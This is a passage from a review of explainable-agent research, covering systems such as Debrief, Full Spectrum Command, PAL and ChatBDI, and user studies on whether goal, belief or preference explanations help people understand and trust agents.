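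In Johnson's example, a pilot on patrol detects an unknown aircraft, closes in and shoots it down. The user asks why the pilot started using its weapons. Debrief needs two altered runs to establish that the other aircraft mattered and five more to identify which of its properties did. These properties include that the aircraft was known to be hostile, that the rules of engagement allowed an attack and that the pilot had chosen a path for the interception. Debrief also reports that in slightly different circumstances the pilot might have flown towards the aircraft to get closer, so the user learns about an alternative without having to supply a foil.

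She can then ask why the pilot believed the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief answers that the aircraft was hostile, that the pilot had identified it electronically and that a radar plane had confirmed this.

Removing facts is difficult for two reasons. If Debrief deletes the belief that an attack is allowed, the pilot's rules may derive it again, so Debrief has to check for this. A pilot may also act because a fact is absent, in which case there may be nothing to remove. Developers can avoid the second problem by recording the absence explicitly, for example with the value "unknown".

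Removing one fact at a time would also miss some causes. Suppose the coffee agent avoids Ann's office if she is out or if her machine is broken, and both are true. Removing either fact alone leaves the decision unchanged, so neither would seem to matter.

Debrief could explain or describe 66 types of event in fights against one or two aircraft. US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried it found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour, although Johnson gives no figures. The pilots often wanted to question statements in the explanations, so Johnson added the questions about beliefs.

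### Asking a soldier about his platoon

Johnson thought the technique would work outside Soar, but the developers of a later explainer found that Debrief relied too heavily on Soar's features to be used directly. They were working on Full Spectrum Command, a training game in which a US Army captain commands about 120 simulated soldiers. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes their explainer. Core and colleagues credit van Lent and colleagues with coining the term "explainable artificial intelligence".

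After a mission, the player can replay it, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about his platoon. The questions cover the platoon's mission, progress, organisation, number of soldiers and remaining ammunition. The explainer finds the answers in a log of thousands of events and puts them into sentence templates.

None of the five questions begins with "why". The player can learn from the game that a platoon will secure the perimeter of a building and then assault it, but not why it does so in that order, because the soldiers' program contains the steps without the reasons for them. Van Lent and colleagues thought it would be unwieldy to write a reason into every task. They preferred to have the program work out its tactics from basic military principles, so that an explainer could retrace its reasoning. This proposal is sensible, but it would move the explanation back inside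 the decision process.

Early versions also answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The developers removed these answers, partly to keep players' attention on their platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that departed from Army doctrine. Removing them may have protected trainees from learning bad tactics, but it also withheld the answers that someone checking the simulation's realism would have wanted most.

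Gomboc and colleagues then connected one explainer to two simulators, Full Spectrum Command and the OneSAF Objective System. The explainer could answer more questions about OneSAF, because OneSAF provided information about units' tasks in a form the explainer could use. When a user asked where a soldier was, for example, the explainer gave his distance and direction from the target in OneSAF but only three coordinates in Full Spectrum Command. It could not answer "why" questions about either simulator. OneSAF, for instance, stored throwing a grenade as a step in a procedure, with no goal attached.

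The logs could also be misleading. Full Spectrum Command once created a task and updated it four times within two milliseconds. The program was only filling in the details, but an explainer that took the log literally would report that the soldier kept changing his mind. OneSAF's log, by contrast, did not show which larger task a unit was carrying out, so the team entered the times of each phase of the mission by hand and looked up the unit's task in the original plan. If the enemy forced the unit to withdraw, the explainer would still report the planned task.

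### Writing the behaviour down twice

To answer "why" questions, an explainer needs to know the goals behind the characters' actions, what each action requires and what it brings about. Core and colleagues set out three ways to get this information, depending on how the simulation stores behaviour:

| How the simulation stores behaviour | How the explainer gets its description | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
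| Plans with explicit goals, preconditions and effects | A program imports it automatically | The simulation must already contain all this information |
| Rules | Developers mark the preconditions and effects, and a program imports them | Developers may change a rule and forget to update the marks |
| Ordinary program code | Developers write it by hand, with help from experts | Every change to the code needs a matching change to the description |

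Rules need marking because their conditions serve different purposes. One condition might require a soldier to have ammunition, while another only stops the rule from running twice.

Core and colleagues give an example of why this matters. Suppose a programming mistake lets a rifleman fire without checking his rules of engagement. An observer would have to watch many runs before seeing him fire when he shouldn't. With an explainer, she could ask about a single shot and see whether the check was part of his reasoning. But this works only if the explainer's description comes from the program. If an expert wrote it by hand and included the check because soldiers are supposed to make it, the explainer would report a check that never happened.

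The team next applied its explainer to a virtual doctor who runs a clinic near a planned military operation. A student plays an Army captain who has to persuade him to move the clinic, ideally without revealing the operation. In the sample conversation, the captain admits that an attack is coming and the doctor refuses to move. Afterwards, the student can ask the doctor about any line. She learns that he refused because he no longer trusted the captain, partly because he felt less solidarity with him after the captain committed to something the doctor didn't want. This explainer could therefore answer some "why" questions, unlike the ones for soldiers.

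*Teaching Negotiation Skills through Practice and Reflection with Virtual Humans* (Core, Traum and colleagues, 2006) reports that the explainer covered the doctor's physical actions more fully than his reasoning in conversation. His physical actions, such as treating patients, already had explicit preconditions and effects, which the team could import almost automatically. They found some bugs in them in the process. His reasoning in conversation consisted of hundreds of rules, and the team linked only the rules about trust to English paraphrases. The student could find out why the doctor's trust had fallen, but probably not why he had changed the subject to a girl who had lost her mother. The explainer offered 110 questions, and Army instructors found the long list awkward and unnatural.

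### A diabetes robot that learns what to ask

In these military systems, people had written the rules or procedures that the characters followed. *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) describes PAL, a system that relied mainly on machine learning to choose its actions. PAL helps children aged 6 to 14 manage type 1 diabetes. They meet a small humanoid robot at the hospital and use an animated version of it on a tablet at home. PAL offers quizzes, tips and other tasks that serve learning goals the child has set with a health professional.

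The part of PAL that chooses actions estimates how much the child knows about each topic, using data from earlier users so that it needs fewer answers from her. In a quiz, it picks topics that should be neither too easy nor too hard. When choosing between games, it favours the one it predicts will most improve her knowledge or happiness.

A separate module explains three kinds of action: asking a quiz question, giving a tip and suggesting a task. The two modules communicate through a shared message board, so the explainer can see which goals the current action serves. It produces an explanation as follows:

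1. It looks up the learning goals for the action. A single video might serve several, such as recognising low blood sugar, talking to friends about diabetes and eating more vegetables.
2. It picks one of them at random, because an explanation that listed them all would be too long.
3. It puts a ready-made description of that goal between an opening phrase and a closing one.

The robot might therefore tell a child that it is asking her this question because it wants her to learn to recognise high blood sugar. An emotional version changes only the wording, from "I want you to learn" to "It would make me happy if you learn".

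These explanations cite goals but no beliefs. They give the child a true purpose for the activity, but because the goal is chosen at random, they may leave out the one that matters most to her. They also don't explain why she got this question rather than another with the same list of goals. That choice depended on the estimate of what she knew, which PAL could have turned into a belief, such as "I think you are still unsure about low blood sugar". Kaptein needed explanations for a trial of whether they motivated children, and does not claim that picking a goal at random is the best method. The children followed suggestions more often without explanations.

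### Fitting goals to a learned controller

PAL's designers had at least written down its goals. A robot that has learned by trial and error may have nothing inside it with a label such as "get coffee". An explainer can still look for goals and beliefs that would account for its behaviour, much as Dennett's onlooker does. One way of doing this is inverse planning. An analyst lists possible combinations of a goal and a belief, works out how an agent with each combination would probably act, and compares this with what the robot did. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination:

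P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal, belief) × P(actions | goal, belief)

The first term on the right is how likely the combination seemed before the actions were observed, and the second is how likely those actions would be if the combination were correct.

Suppose a robot controlled by a neural network leaves an office. The kitchen is to the left and the coffee shop to the right, and both destinations seem equally likely at first. To allow for detours, the analyst assumes that each step has an 80 per cent chance of taking the robot towards its destination and a 20 per cent chance of taking it away. The robot then takes three steps to the right. The probability of this is 0.8³ = 0.512 if it is going to the shop and 0.2³ = 0.008 if it is going to the kitchen. The probability that it is going to the shop is therefore 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 98 per cent.

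Beliefs are harder to fit. The robot may walk to the shop because it wants good coffee, or because it wants any coffee and believes that the kitchen is closed. The analyst can't tell which by watching the walk. She can change the situation, as Debrief did, by running the controller in a simulation where the kitchen is plainly open. If the robot still goes to the shop, it is more likely to want good coffee.

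The method is limited to the combinations on the analyst's list. If the network has learned to follow the busiest corridor, and that corridor leads to the shop, the calculation will still give 98 per cent for the shop. To find the mistake, the analyst would have to test the robot when the corridor was empty. A goal that passes many such tests is still an observer's interpretation of the robot's behaviour.

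### Letting a language model do the talking

An explainer can also leave an agent's decisions and records unchanged and only put them into English. The simulated helpline child already works this way. *Let Me Talk to You!*, by Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, describes ChatBDI, a 2025 system that adds conversation to existing Jason programs without changing their source code. When the program starts, ChatBDI sends each agent extra plans for listing its beliefs and the triggers and conditions of its plans, handing over the plans themselves, and reporting that it hasn't understood a message.

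Suppose the owner of the beer robot types "There is beer in the fridge". ChatBDI translates this in three steps:

1. It finds the closest match in the robot's own vocabulary, here `available(beer,fridge)`. It does this by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of text.
2. A language model decides whether the owner is stating something, asking something or requesting an action.
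3. The language model adapts the matching term to fit what she wrote.

The robot then handles the result like a message from another agent. The language model also turns the robot's formal messages into English. The robot's beliefs, goals and plans stay symbolic, and the Jason interpreter still selects the robot's actions.

A mistranslation can still affect the agent's behaviour. An agent normally adds the statements it receives to its beliefs. If the language model translates the question "Is there beer in the fridge?" as a statement, the robot may believe that there is beer in the fridge and act on that belief.

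Gatti and colleagues tested the translation on 229 sentences from ten applications, using small models that ran on a laptop. These were the average results:

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Finding the closest term | 82.9% |
| Identifying the kind of message | 63.6% |
| Producing the exact content | 25.2% |
| Getting both the kind and the content right | 17.5% |

The best models did much better, scoring over 90 per cent for the kind of message and 45 per cent for the content. Some of the content errors involved only capital letters or quotation marks, which a simple program could correct. Larger models would probably also make fewer mistakes. But all these tests concern translation from the user to the agent. Explanations require translation from the agent to the user, which Gatti and colleagues demonstrate without measuring its accuracy.

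In the ChatBDI demonstration, a user asks how the beer robot handles the goal `has(owner,beer)`. The robot sends its plans for that goal to the language model, which describes when each one applies and what it involves. The user learns what the robot might do when its owner wants a beer, but not which plan it used on a particular occasion or why. To explain that, ChatBDI would have to give the language model entries from an execution trace.

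The wording could still depart from the record. A language model might describe the robot's ordering plan as "I order beer if I look in the fridge and find none", although the plan requires only that the robot is at the fridge and has no record of beer there. It might add that the robot orders beer so that its owner won't run out, a purpose the plan does not contain. Both sentences would sound natural, and a user would have no reason to doubt them. Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may distort what the agent intends.

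ChatBDI could check each English sentence by translating it back into the agent's terms and comparing the result with the agent's original version. At the accuracy Gatti and colleagues report, this would reject many good sentences along with the bad ones. ChatBDI could also show the plan next to its description, which would help a programmer but not most owners of a beer robot. For these owners, it might be safer to state the reasons in fixed templates, as Full Spectrum Command does for its answers, and to use the language model only to interpret their questions.

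## Which explanations people prefer

Someone has to decide which reasons go into an explanation, whichever program words it. A household robot could tell its owner what it wanted, what it believed, why it preferred one option to another, or several of these. Since 2009, researchers have asked people to judge such explanations, and the results seem to conflict. Navy instructors mostly chose explanations that gave goals, people new to firefighting mostly chose ones that gave beliefs, and people reading about a phone assistant liked ones that included its preferences.

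### Instructors, novices and cooks

The earliest evidence comes from three small studies that Harbers and colleagues analyse together. Each study used explanations from working BDI agents and examined whether people's preferences depend on how an action relates to the goal above it in the hierarchy ("all", "seq", "one" or "if").

In the first study, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy spent about 20 minutes playing the officer in command during a fire aboard a ship. They then explained 12 of the characters' actions in the way they thought would most help a trainee. Of the 88 explanations they wrote, 62 contained one element and 26 contained two, an average of 1.3. The researchers could classify every element as either a goal (62) or a belief (52).

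The instructors then saw the same actions with four ready-made explanations and chose the most useful:

| Explanation chosen | For three "all" actions | For nine "seq" actions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal directly above (G+1) | 33% | 51% |
| Goal two levels up (G+2) | 50% | 21% |
| Belief directly above (B+1) | 13% | 28% |
| Belief two levels up (B+2) | 4% | 0% |

The instructors chose a goal about 75 per cent of the time, averaged over the 12 actions, but goals made up only 54 per cent of the elements in their own explanations. The multiple-choice format may have exaggerated their preference for goals, because an instructor who wanted to give both a goal and a belief had to drop one.

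In the second study, 20 people unfamiliar with firefighting read about a house fire and chose the explanations that best helped them understand the leading firefighter's job. This time Gnext replaced B+2.

| Explanation chosen | For five "all" actions | For four "one" actions | For four "seq" actions | For three "if" actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal directly above (G+1) | 25% | 8% | 43% | 2% |
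| Goal two levels up (G+2) | 16% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| Belief directly above (B+1) | 50% | 85% | 34% | 97% |
| Next goal or action (Gnext) | 9% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Here people chose beliefs as the explanation about 64 per cent of the time. They almost always did so when the agent had picked between options or had acted only because a certain condition held.

For the third study, the researchers wanted a task in which experts were easy to find, so they built a virtual cook that makes pancakes. Thirty people who knew how to make pancakes rated how useful explanations of its actions were, from 1 to 5. Each person rated only one type of explanation, so each average below comes from ten people.

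| Explanation rated | For three "all" actions | For three "one" actions | For four "seq" actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal directly above (G+1) | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Belief directly above (B+1) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Next goal or action (Gnext) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The cooks rated the goal directly above the action higher than the belief for all three kinds of action, although the difference for "seq" actions was tiny. None of the explanations did very well. The highest scores were 3.4, 3.0 and 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. The midpoint of that scale is 3, although Harbers and colleagues describe these scores as above the average of 2.5.

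The cooks also marked which goals and beliefs in the agent's goal hierarchy they would use themselves. They marked an average of 1.7 per action, or 1.5 excluding one person who marked far more than the others, and they often marked both a belief and a goal. The single-element explanations may have scored poorly because each left out half of what people wanted. Broekens and colleagues, who ran this study, concluded that every action seemed to need at least one element besides the goal above it.

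### The guidelines and their support

From the three studies, Harbers and colleagues derived rules for choosing what an agent should say:

- By default, give the belief and the goal directly above the action (B+1 and G+1).
- For an "all" action whose parent goal is one step in a sequence, add what comes next (Gnext).
- For a "one" action, give B+1 with the goal two levels up (G+2).

A firefighter agent following the default might say, "I believed there was a victim inside, and I wanted to rescue her." Nobody in the three studies rated such a pair, but the default is a reasonable inference from the results, because each half did fairly well on its own when people chose or rated explanations, and the cooks often marked both.

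The other two rules have less evidence behind them. The rule about Gnext is based on three pancake actions, for which Gnext scored 3.4 and G+1 scored 3.2, and different people gave the two ratings. The novices chose Gnext for only 9 per cent of "all" actions. They chose G+2 for "one" actions just as rarely as they chose G+1, and the cooks never rated G+2. There is a good argument for using G+2, because the goal directly above a choice may be uninformative to the listener, but this is not a finding about preferences. Harbers and colleagues say that their own results are not conclusive.

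Broekens and colleagues drew slightly different rules from the cooks' markings. For a choice between options, they suggest giving the goal above the action, the condition on that goal and the condition on the action. When an action starts a new phase of the job, they suggest giving the goal above it and the condition that made the agent adopt that goal. These explanations have two or three elements, so following either set of rules gives explanations with more elements than most of the navy instructors included.

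### Children and their parents

In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) asked whether children and adults want different explanations. They took a small humanoid robot to a Dutch camp for children with type 1 diabetes, where 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents took part. The robot described nine things it had done to help an imaginary child called Jimmy and offered two explanations for each, one giving the belief directly above the action and the other the goal. For example, it had told Jimmy to take dextrose when his blood sugar was low. The belief explanation was that Jimmy didn't yet know how to correct low blood sugar, and the goal explanation was that the robot wanted to teach him how to cope with it.

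Participants chose the explanation that best helped them understand each action. The median child chose the goal for six of the nine actions and the median parent for seven, and both children and parents chose goals significantly more often than chance would predict. The difference between children and parents is much less well established than this preference for goals. It was only just significant (p = 0.042), and participants took part in small groups that heard everything in the same order, which makes their answers less independent than the test assumes.

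Kaptein and colleagues had expected this difference because adults want to know the purpose of what they are being taught. In his thesis, Kaptein also considers that the children may have been keener than the adults to take a robot's perspective, which a listener has to do to understand its beliefs. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The choice between a belief and a goal may also have mattered less here than it appears from the numbers. If the robot gave Jimmy advice because he didn't know what to do, it evidently wanted him to learn. Likewise, someone who hears either explanation of the dextrose can more or less work out the other.

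Beliefs and goals also leave out emotions, which people mention when they can answer freely. In an online experiment that Kaptein reports, participants watched films of a robot or a human actor coping with a distressing situation, and typed their own explanations of the behaviour. They referred to emotions in both cases, and only slightly less often for the robot. The researchers chose distressing situations because they expected emotions to matter there, so the result doesn't show that a robot should mention emotions when it explains routine actions, such as fetching a cup.

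### Testing the pair directly

*The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024) tested the combination that Harbers and colleagues had recommended. Its online survey of 468 people in the UK covered 28 actions by a household robot. For example, the robot prepared a meal and explained that it was close to a usual mealtime.

Each participant saw every action once, with a single explanation. Seven of the explanations gave a belief, seven gave a goal, seven gave both and seven merely restated the action. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how useful each one was in helping them understand what the robot had done. Adding up the ratings gives each person a total between 7 and 49 for each kind of explanation:

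| Explanation | Median total | Equivalent rating from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and goal | 42 | 6.0 |
| Belief | 38 | 5.4 |
| Goal | 36 | 5.1 |
| Restated action | 20 | 2.9 |

Sixty-four per cent of participants gave the explanation combining a belief and a goal their highest total rating, alone or tied. This study is the best evidence for the default rule because the sample was large, the researchers registered their predictions before collecting the data, and participants also rated a restatement of the action as a baseline with no explanatory content. Adding a goal to a belief raised the typical rating by only about half a point, while giving a belief instead of restating the action raised it by about two and a half points.

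The small difference between beliefs and goals was not significant in the main analysis. Kopecka and colleagues then subtracted each person's total for the restated actions from their other totals, to adjust for people who rate everything highly. After this adjustment, beliefs scored significantly higher than goals, with medians of 16 and 14. The subtraction can't change which of the two a person rated higher, so the result probably changed because the second test compared three kinds of explanation instead of four, which made it more sensitive to small differences. The finding suggests at most a slight preference for beliefs.

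Participants with a positive attitude to the robot rated every explanation higher, even the restated actions. People who tend to attribute behaviour to both the person and the circumstances gave higher ratings specifically to the combined explanation, which covers both. But a one-point increase on the measure added only about 0.6 to the explanation's total rating out of 49, so a designer would gain little by tailoring explanations to this tendency.

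### Adding preferences

None of these studies included valuings, the preferences that Winikoff's algorithm reports when an agent had more than one option. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, tested them with a story about a phone assistant called SAM. The user normally walks or cycles home, but one day SAM buys a bus ticket without being asked. Its full explanation has five parts:

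- **Beliefs:** no bicycle was available, and there was money for the bus.
- **Valuing:** the bus was quicker than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user.
- **Link:** the user needed a ticket in order to take the bus.
- **Goal:** SAM wanted to allow the user to catch the bus.

Seventy-four people, recruited partly through lectures at a New Zealand business school, ranked this explanation and four shorter ones:

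| Explanation | Number of parts | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and valuing | 3 | First |
| Beliefs, valuing, link and goal | 5 | Joint second |
| Valuing only | 1 | Joint second |
| Beliefs and goal | 3 | Joint last |
| Beliefs only | 2 | Joint last |

"Joint" means that the difference in ranking was not statistically significant. All three explanations with a valuing ranked above the two without one. In Winikoff and Sidorenko's statistical model, including a valuing multiplied the odds of preferring an explanation by about 11. Including beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and including a goal by 1.7, but these two effects did not differ significantly. Including a link cut the odds by about two thirds.

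The ranking is more reliable than the multipliers. The model estimates the effects of four kinds of content from only five explanations, so no explanations are left to test it on. For example, only the longest explanation had a link, and Winikoff and Sidorenko point out that people may have disliked its length rather than the link.

The story also gave the valuing an advantage. A user who usually walks or cycles wants to know why SAM chose neither. The missing bicycle rules out cycling, but none of the beliefs rule out walking, so only the valuing explains why SAM didn't choose it. The goal adds very little, because a user whose phone has just bought a bus ticket can guess that she is meant to catch the bus.

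The valuing in this story compares two options, gives the reason one is better and links that reason to what the user cares about. A bare preference, such as "I preferred the bus to walking", would also be a valuing, but people might have liked it much less. The result therefore supports giving the reason for a preference more than it supports merely stating one. It doesn't depend entirely on SAM, because an earlier survey by Winikoff and colleagues also found that people favoured explanations with valuings.

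### How long an explanation should be

Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that the single-factor explanations of earlier studies are too short. This seems to contradict the navy instructors, whose explanations mostly had only one element, but the difference may arise because the instructors were writing explanations while the participants in the later surveys were reading them. Someone who writes a dozen explanations has a reason to keep each one brief, and an instructor who has just played the scenario may leave out whatever seems obvious. Reading a second clause takes a survey participant almost no effort. The disagreement may also be smaller than it seems, since the pair that Kopecka and colleagues' participants liked best has two elements, as did 30 per cent of the instructors' explanations.

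The number of parts in an explanation is a poor guide to how much people will prefer it. In the SAM survey, the valuing alone did as well as the five-part explanation and better than two beliefs with a goal. The lower-ranked explanations gave no reason for not walking, and a longer explanation without that reason did no better than a shorter one.

People seem to dislike explanations with unnecessary parts. In the kitchen survey by Wang and colleagues, explanations with a redundant action or a long list of beliefs scored lower than those limited to the key circumstances. In the SAM survey, participants considered the five-part explanation as valid as the top-ranked one, but found it harder to imagine a human giving it. So a designer can reasonably aim for explanations with two or three factors, provided each answers part of the question.

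### Why some people chose goals and others beliefs

Harbers and colleagues suggest that the audience's expertise explains the conflicting findings on whether people prefer explanations that give goals or beliefs. Malle's research indicates that beliefs are harder to infer than goals, so a novice may need to be told the agent's beliefs. An expert can work them out and may be more interested in the agent's larger purpose. Kaptein and colleagues' results seem to fit this account, since families living with diabetes know a lot about the disease and preferred explanations that gave goals.

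However, much of the difference between the instructors and the novices disappears when we compare their answers about the same kinds of action. The instructors judged only "all" and "seq" actions. Seven of the 16 actions the novices judged were "one" or "if" actions, for which they overwhelmingly chose beliefs. For "seq" actions, the instructors chose beliefs 28 per cent of the time and the novices 34 per cent. A large difference remains for "all" actions (17 and 50 per cent), but these figures come from three actions in one study and five in the other, and the studies used different fires and offered different answers.

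Expertise also does not predict the later results. If familiarity with a task led people to prefer goals as explanations, most adults should have preferred them from a household robot, because they are familiar with kitchens and housework. Kopecka and colleagues found no such preference, and Wang and colleagues' participants found a robot's high-level goal much less useful than the circumstances behind its action.

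The kind of action partly explains this. When an agent acts only under a certain condition, or picks one option from several, the listener learns something about the situation from the belief that the action alone doesn't reveal. For a step in a fixed sequence, the belief may only record progress, such as that the previous step is finished. Harbers and colleagues note that such beliefs usually belong to "all" and "seq" actions, which would explain why the novices chose beliefs less often for them. But the cooks judged "one" actions too, and they rated goals above beliefs (3.0 against 2.4), so the kind of action can't be the whole explanation either.

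The way researchers asked the question also matters. The instructors judged what would help somebody else, while the novices judged what helped them. The instructors, the novices and the families at the camp had to pick a single answer, which shows which reason people would keep if they could have only one. Kopecka and colleagues let people rate each explanation separately and found differences of only a couple of points out of 49, compared with the large preferences in the earlier studies. The cooks also rated explanations separately, but each saw only one type, so none of them compared a goal with a belief.

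Most of the results fit a simpler account, in which people prefer reasons that tell them something they don't already know. Wang and colleagues' participants already knew the robot's task, and SAM's goal was obvious from the ticket. At the diabetes camp, by contrast, the robot's goals described what it was trying to teach, which its actions didn't always make clear. The novices could see that a firefighter wanted to deal with the fire, but not which facts had led him to choose one method over another.

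A weakness of this account is that it's easy to decide after the fact what people must have known. None of the studies measured what participants could infer before they read the explanation. To test the account, researchers could ask people to guess an agent's goal and belief from its action, then see whether they prefer to hear the one they got wrong. They would also need to show the same actions and explanations to experts and novices, as Kaptein proposed, to settle how much expertise matters. Until then, giving a belief with a goal is a sensible default, because it includes whichever one the listener is missing.

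### What people cannot judge from a written scenario

Apart from the navy instructors, who had played through their scenario, participants judged actions from descriptions. This can change which explanation seems useful. "The floor was dirty" is informative to someone who has read only that a robot started cleaning, but not to someone standing on the floor. Kopecka and colleagues acknowledge that their participants could not observe the context of an action, and beliefs about the context are what a person in the room is most likely to know already.

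Surveys also understate the burden of long explanations, because participants read each one only once, with nothing else to do. A robot's owner may hear the same explanation every evening while she is cooking, and after the first week she might prefer a single reason or none at all.

Participants also could not tell whether an explanation was true. A high rating for valuings is a good reason to report an agent's preference when it has one, but it also gives designers an incentive to invent one when it doesn't.

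Finally, participants said how much an explanation helped them understand, but nobody checked whether they had understood. A person can find SAM's answer about the bus clear and still be unable to predict what SAM would do tomorrow if a bicycle were available. Winikoff's 2026 experiment therefore measured people's preferences separately from the effects of the explanations.

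## Whether explanations improve understanding, trust and performance

Testing whether explanations help requires comparing people who receive them with people who don't, and measuring more than whether people like them. Most researchers have asked people how well they understood the agent or how much they trusted it. A few have timed a team at work, counted how often people followed an agent's advice, or quizzed people about what the agent was doing. So far, these measures have not all improved together, as builders of BDI agents have tended to expect they would.

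### A race to deliver coloured blocks

Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues argue in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* that people working with an agent can coordinate with it more easily if they know its plans. They also expect explanations to increase trust, which people need before they will act on what the agent tells them.

They tested this with BlocksWorld for Teams, a computer game in which a person and an agent fetch coloured blocks from rooms and deliver them in a fixed order as fast as possible. Each player can carry one block at a time. The players can't see each other, and they can't see what is in a room without entering it. If they don't coordinate, they may search the same room or fetch the same colour twice.

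In both versions of the game, the agent, written in the BDI language GOAL, reported what it found and what it did, for example that it was going to Room C1. In the version with explanations, it also gave its goal, for example that it was going to Room B3 to search for an orange block. The experiment therefore compared announcements with and without reasons.

Sixteen people played one round with each version, in an order balanced across the group. Each round had six blocks and the same total distance.

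| Measure | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 596 seconds | 593 seconds |
| "I had a good idea of what the agent was doing" (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| "I understood the reasons behind the agent's behavior" (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| The agent performed effectively (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| The team performed effectively (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| People who found the amount of information just enough | 15 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

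Among the ratings, only the difference in knowing what the agent was doing was significant (p = 0.03). Giving reasons improved people's sense of what the agent was doing but not why. This improvement may have come from the added goals, which also described what the agent was doing. For example, a player who hears that the agent is going to Room C2 to deliver a light green block knows which block to leave alone. She wouldn't know this if she heard only the room.

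Even this improvement is uncertain, because the researchers compared seven ratings. If explanations had affected none of them, there would still be roughly a one in five chance of at least one result this strong. The evidence that people wanted the extra information is firmer.

Finishing times were almost identical with and without explanations, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. People finished their second round an average of 45 seconds faster than their first, and even that difference was not significant (p = 0.26). Explanations could have sped people up or slowed them down by most of a minute without the researchers being able to tell.

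Harbers and colleagues suggest five reasons why the explanations didn't speed up the teams:

- People may have lost as much time reading the explanations as they gained from them.
- Several players assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate, and it did, so they had nothing to correct.
- Chance and mistakes affected the times. Some players confused yellow with light green, for example, and some were lucky in finding blocks.
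- The task may have been so simple that people could work out the agent's reasons from its actions.
- The agent explained only its goals, not its strategy.

The last two seem the most convincing. People rated their understanding of the agent's reasons at 5.7 out of 7 without any explanation, which left little room for improvement. Chance and mistakes would make a benefit harder to detect but would not remove it. Players may have had too little time to read the explanations, because they sometimes had several things to do at once, but the game's designers had slowed the robots down to leave time for messages. Harbers and colleagues propose testing the second reason with a less capable agent, such as a colour-blind one, whose explanations would include information people had not assumed.

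They also compared people's ratings of their team with its performance. In the rounds with explanations, the correlation was −0.55, which they take to mean that people misjudged their teams' performance. But they measured performance in seconds, where a lower number is better, and don't say whether they reversed the scale. If they didn't, the teams that rated themselves highly tended to be faster.

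### Quizzing people in the middle of a rescue

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) reports a larger online experiment, which Verhagen and his colleagues first published in 2022. Seventy-two people each worked with a virtual robot called RescueBot to find eight injured people and animals and carry them to safety in the right order. The experiment tested what participants knew about the robot instead of asking how well they thought they understood it. RescueBot was a rule-based program, not strictly a BDI agent, but it gave similar reasons for its actions, including its goals, its beliefs and the limits of its abilities.

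Each participant worked with one of four versions:

- The silent version spoke only when it needed help.
- The transparent version reported its actions, decisions and findings.
- The explaining version also gave reasons. It might say that it was going to a room because that was the closest one nobody had searched.
- The adaptive version mostly dropped reasons it had already given, and sent fewer messages when time was short.

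Each participant did the task twice. In one round, the person and the robot each had four victims to rescue and hardly depended on each other. In the other, they shared all eight, and RescueBot required help because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from injured girls. Verhagen paused each round twice to ask eight questions, such as where RescueBot was and which victims it had found.

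People trusted RescueBot more and felt they understood it better when it communicated, with no evidence that the messages increased their workload. In the round where the person and the robot depended on each other, people with the explaining version also knew more about the robot than people with the silent one. The other two versions did not significantly improve this knowledge compared with the silent one.

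This is better evidence of understanding than a rating, but it doesn't show that the reasons caused the improvement. The explaining version gave people all the information that the transparent version did, so its advantage over the silent version may have come from that information. Several of the questions were also about facts such as the robot's location, which people could learn from its announcements.

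Teams tended to perform better when the person knew more about RescueBot, especially when the two depended on each other, but Verhagen does not list better team performance among the effects of explanation. More knowledge may have helped, but skilled players could also have been better at both the rescue and the quiz.

Explanations led people to rely on RescueBot more. Verhagen measured reliance as the share of victims that the person found first but RescueBot rescued. RescueBot moved more slowly than the participants, so leaving more victims to it would not necessarily have made the team faster.

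### Explanations as part of training

Explanations may help trainees more than teammates, because trainees can study them after the exercise instead of reading them while they work. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues (2012), in *Virtual reality negotiation training increases negotiation knowledge and skill*, tested a training system with 42 people, divided into a control group, a group that trained once and a group that trained repeatedly. The researchers measured participants' knowledge of negotiation, the value of their final deal and their skill in conversation.

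The groups differed in how much training they had, not in whether a virtual character explained itself, so any improvement could come from practice, familiarity with the exercise or any other part of the training. To isolate the effect of explanations, the researchers would have needed another group that trained with the same character but never heard its reasons.

*Simulated thoughts in virtual reality for negotiation training enhance self-efficacy and knowledge* describes a later system that plays a voice-over of thoughts to the trainee while she negotiates with virtual characters. As the title indicates, the training improved people's knowledge and their confidence in their own ability. But the voice-over gives the trainee a line of thinking and doesn't explain the other side's reasons. These studies therefore don't show whether the firefighting trainee would give clearer orders after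 hearing why her virtual teammate entered the house.

### Making surprising behaviour acceptable

Explanations have a more consistent effect on how people judge a robot's behaviour. In *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations on How Humans Understand and Evaluate*, Stange and Kopp (2020) asked people about a social robot's actions, which seemed intentional but varied in how surprising or desirable they were. The robot named its action, gave a reason for it (a strategy or a need), or combined the two.

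All the explanations made the behaviour seem more understandable and desirable. Naming the action worked about as well as giving a reason, and combining the two worked best. The result for naming the action seems to conflict with the household-robot survey by Kopecka and colleagues, in which people gave restated actions low ratings. However, the participants in that survey already knew what the robot had done. When a robot does something strange, people may not know what it is trying to do, so naming the action could be informative.

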